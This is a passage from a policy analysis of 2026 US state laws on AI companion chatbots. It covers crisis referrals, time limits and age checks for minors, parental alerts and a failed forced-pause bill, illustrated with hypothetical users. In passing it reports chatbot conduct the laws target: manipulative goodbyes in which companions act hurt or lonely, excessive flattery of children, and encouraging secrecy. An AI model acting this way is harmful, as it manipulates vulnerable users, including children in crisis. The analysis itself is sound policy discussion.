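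The difference matters because people also confide in chatbots that companies don't sell as companions, as Adam Raine did with ChatGPT. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

### When a referral isn't enough

Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to have procedures for escalating beyond a first offer of help when users show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

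The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *A-Eng. SB 1546*, an earlier version of the law, would have required the chatbot to keep referring the user to a crisis line until the suicidal statements stopped. After each such message, Dana might have received the same card she had already dismissed.

The final law, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), instead requires "additional intervention" if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The company must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide what the chatbot does. This is more sensible than repeating a phone number, because a clinician might have the chatbot ask Dana directly about suicide or help her contact a friend.

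But under Oregon's law, the chatbot itself provides the additional intervention, so a company could comply without bringing in a person or escalating the way crisis lines do. The law also doesn't settle whether the user may refuse. One company might offer Dana a counsellor, while another might pause the conversation if it could defend that as good clinical practice.

Companies must publish their protocols, so outsiders can at least compare them. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

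Oregon also requires a break reminder at least every three hours for users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from acting hurt or lonely when these users try to leave. That rule covers some of the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

### California's locked time limits

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. The final text is on GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site (*SB 1119*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use companion chatbots must limit each child to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits.

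Companies must also switch off notifications and, for the most part, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. A parent can adjust each of these settings, and can block access completely for a child under 16. If no parent has linked an account, the settings stay locked.

This would stop teenagers from escaping ChatGPT's restrictions by unlinking a parent's account, as they can now. If Leo unlinked his account, the limits would return to one hour and two hours. His mother could allow four hours if she thought that was fine.

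The limits have several weaknesses, though:

- The daily limit covers all of one company's companion chatbots, but Leo could spend two more hours with another company's.
- The law doesn't define a session or set a minimum break between sessions. A company might let him start again after a minute.
- He could still use both hours in the middle of the night, because the law doesn't set a bedtime.
- An 8-year-old and a 17-year-old start with the same time limits.
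- The limits have no exception for a child who is in crisis when the time runs out.

The last is the most serious because a teenager who had just begun to talk about suicide would lose the conversation, though the company could keep a link to a crisis line on the screen after the chat closes. The law should have let the chatbot keep responding while it connected the child with a person.

Leo also has no formal role in setting the limit. A company could let him choose a stricter one, but the law gives the decision to his mother. If she ignores the controls, the state's default applies. That helps some teenagers whose parents pay little attention, but it also restricts those who sleep well and have no parent willing to link an account.

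Adam's Law also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child return frequently, or flattering a child excessively. Companies must also assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and act to reduce those risks. These duties may matter more for Leo than the time limits, because they could make it easier for him to stop.

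Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the act repeals SB 243's rules for minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties begin in July. As the statute is worded, California will therefore stop requiring three-hour break reminders six months before the new protections start.

A court could also block California's time limits, as a federal judge did with Virginia's similar default for social media. If a court struck them down, the rest of Adam's Law could survive, because the act makes its provisions separable.

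### Working out who gets the limits

A company covered by Adam's Law must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. Many other state laws protect minors only when the company knows, or has reason to know, their age.

For apps, California relies mainly on the phone or computer's operating system for a user's age. Eichen and Leong explain that the system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then passes an age bracket to the app (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over). An app could learn that Leo is between 13 and 15 without seeing his ID. But if he entered a false age when setting up his phone, the bracket might be wrong.

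The signal may be missing when someone uses a chatbot through a web browser. The company must then meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires it to have reasonably determined that the user isn't a minor. The state's proposed rules allow methods such as facial analysis, government ID, and cryptographic checks that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Asking for a date of birth isn't enough.

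The locked limits can also apply to adults. A company that chooses not to check ages must apply the one-hour and two-hour limits to Dana unless it actually knows she is an adult. A rule meant for children would have ended her conversation two hours ago. She could probably lift the limits by proving her age, but few people would want to do that while in despair at two in the morning.

Colorado and Georgia also require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, according to Tobey and colleagues. Georgia requires this only when it is proportionate to the risk that a minor will reach features that can produce sexually explicit content.

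### When a company must tell a parent

Contrary to some press accounts, Adam's Law doesn't always require a company to tell a parent that a child is in danger. If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

1. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child. The company must also tell the child that it is notifying the parent.
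2. Give the child a simple way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line.

Even when a child is in imminent danger, the company can meet this particular duty by offering help. If Leo wrote that he was about to kill himself, the company could either alert his mother or show him a button that connects him to 988. It would have met the duty even if he ignored the button.

Some flexibility is reasonable because a parent may be asleep, or may be the person the child is afraid of. But the button is cheaper than having staff review cases and contact families, so a company could choose it every time. A better rule would make the crisis line available to every child in danger and also require an alert to a linked parent unless the alert itself seemed dangerous.

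Section 21812.5 adds a separate duty that usually comes too late to prevent the harm. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must notify a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so. This applies even if the parent never linked an account. A company that showed Leo the button might therefore have no duty to tell his mother until it knew he had seriously hurt himself.

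The same section requires the company to keep conversations showing serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This duty begins once the company has alerted a parent about an imminent threat, or knows of a death or serious self-harm. The records could help a family find out what happened, but keeping them also leaves a teenager's most private messages on the company's servers.

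All these duties depend on what the company detects or learns. A company with a poor detector would find fewer imminent threats, so it would have to notify fewer parents. Independent audits might expose this, but existing chatbots don't need their first audit until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That exemption could cover many smaller companion apps.

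Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently failed to apply the time limits to 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million.

Children who suffer actual harm, or parents acting for them, can also sue over violations of the main safety rules. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's other AI and privacy bills that year left enforcement to public authorities. Leo's lost sleep might not be enough for a lawsuit, because a claim for emotional harm requires serious emotional distress.

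### New York's ban on companion features

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which goes further than the state's earlier law. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that, from 1 January 2027, companies may not provide any of twelve "unsafe" features to users under 18.

The list in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) includes encouraging suicide or secrecy, offering flattery or personal opinions, and suggesting that the chatbot is alive or has a personal relationship with the user. A chatbot could still help Leo with his homework, but it couldn't act as his friend.

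New York makes this decision for every family, so Leo's mother can't allow the features, whereas in California she could raise his time limit. But New York doesn't limit how long he may chat, so he could still spend four hours a night with a less personal chatbot. The law is closer to Conly's trans-fat ban than to a cap on use.

Two of the prohibitions could make it harder to protect a child in crisis. One stops the chatbot from using information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life if the minor shared it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. That should make the chatbot feel less like an intimate friend, but it could also stop the chatbot from connecting a vague remark with a suicide plan the child described a week earlier. California's memory rule has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, but New York's text does not.

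The other prohibits unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If a teenager only hints at suicide, a cautious company might worry that asking directly would break the law. The attorney general can issue rules and should make clear that safety questions are allowed.

The definition is also broad, covering generative AI systems that hold an ongoing, adaptive conversation in ordinary language, with exceptions for tools limited to purposes such as customer service. Business groups objected that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The objection seems exaggerated for a chatbot that can answer questions without flattering users or pretending to be their friend, but it is fairer for companies that can't reliably prevent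 their models from expressing a personal opinion.

Adults can keep the banned features only if the company has used an approved method to establish that they aren't minors, so it would have to check Dana's age for her companion to go on playing her friend. The company must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government ID or keeps her anonymous to the company. It must delete the information after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

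The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

### The forced pause that failed

California also considered a forced pause for people in crisis, including adults. As introduced in February 2026, AB 1988 would have required chatbots to respond to a user's first crisis message with sympathy and a link to 988. If the user repeated or escalated the message, the chatbot would have had to stop replying for 20 minutes.

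In April, legislators replaced the fixed pause with one that depended on human review. After a user's first message expressing an intent or desire to harm themselves or others, the chatbot would have warned them that a second such message within 72 hours would trigger a pause. After the second, it would have stopped its normal replies and shown links to 988 until a moderator read the messages and decided what to do under the company's policy. The moderator could have resumed the chat, closed the account, or notified a contact or the authorities.

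Dana's two sentences might not have met the bill's test, just as they might not have met the criteria in 988's policy on dispatch. If they had met the bill's test, the second sentence would have stopped the chatbot from responding.

The bill's author, Gail Pellerin, argued that a pause would create a clear break and direct people to trained professionals, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, cited research suggesting that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm within minutes. This is a good argument for bringing in a person quickly but a weaker one for a pause, because the person who reviewed Dana's messages wouldn't necessarily have talked to her.

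The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, supported the bill, but its staff asked whether moderators should have training in suicidal crises, what evidence supported the 72-hour window, and whether the bill should limit how long a review could take. Without a training requirement or a time limit, Dana could have waited until morning for an untrained employee to read her messages.

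CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. It argued that human review threatened privacy, that the definition could capture people who weren't in crisis, and that fixed procedures would prevent companies from following better clinical advice as it emerged. A cable industry group wanted a narrower definition of companion chatbots, modelled on New York's, to exclude general-purpose tools.

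CCIA's concern about false positives is sound, even though its members have an obvious interest in avoiding costly rules. A novelist who wrote two convincing suicide scenes in three days could have lost access until a stranger read them. The opponents have a weaker case against human review itself, because a company that imposes a serious intervention needs someone to check whether the flag was correct.

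The Assembly passed the bill, but the Senate's privacy committee never voted on it. The legislative record shows that three hearings were scheduled there in June and that each was cancelled at the request of the bill's author. *Legislative Update* (Helms, 2026), a memo to the Board, confirms that the bill died in that committee. California therefore has no law requiring a crisis pause.

### China, Congress and the European Union

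China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further for adults than any of the American laws in the table. If a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up would suggest a break. The rules now in force may differ from this draft.

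The human takeover in that draft is close to what evidence from crisis lines supports, but that evidence gives less support to contacting someone automatically.

Levy reported in late October 2026 that the US Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it. A month earlier, according to WilmerHale, leading AI executives had met Trump to endorse a federal approach that favours self-regulation. The CHATBOT Act includes parental controls and the GUARD Act includes age checks, but neither focuses on adults in crisis.

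The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, according to CCIA, which warned that the act could duplicate existing rules. A Commission proposal doesn't bind companies until the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve it.

### What adults get

None of the American laws in the table requires a company that knows a user is an adult to pause the conversation or alert another person. Oregon's law leaves room for a firmer response, and Colorado's and Georgia's may too, but companies have a lot of discretion over what happens after Dana dismisses the card.

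Adults can't refuse every safety measure, because the duty to detect suicidal statements requires companies to scan adults' messages too.

These laws also set only minimum duties, so a company may go further and lock Dana out or call the police. No statute in the table would require it to review that decision afterwards, the way a 988 centre must. The law therefore leaves companies much of the choice about how to intervene with adults, and their incentives can push them to do too little or too much.

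Respect for adults' choices doesn't explain why the offers they get are so limited. Under Adam's Law, a company can meet its duty to a child in imminent danger by providing a direct connection to a crisis line. California could require companies to offer adults the same connection without restricting anyone. Dana could refuse it too, but it would be a better offer than a phone number on a card.
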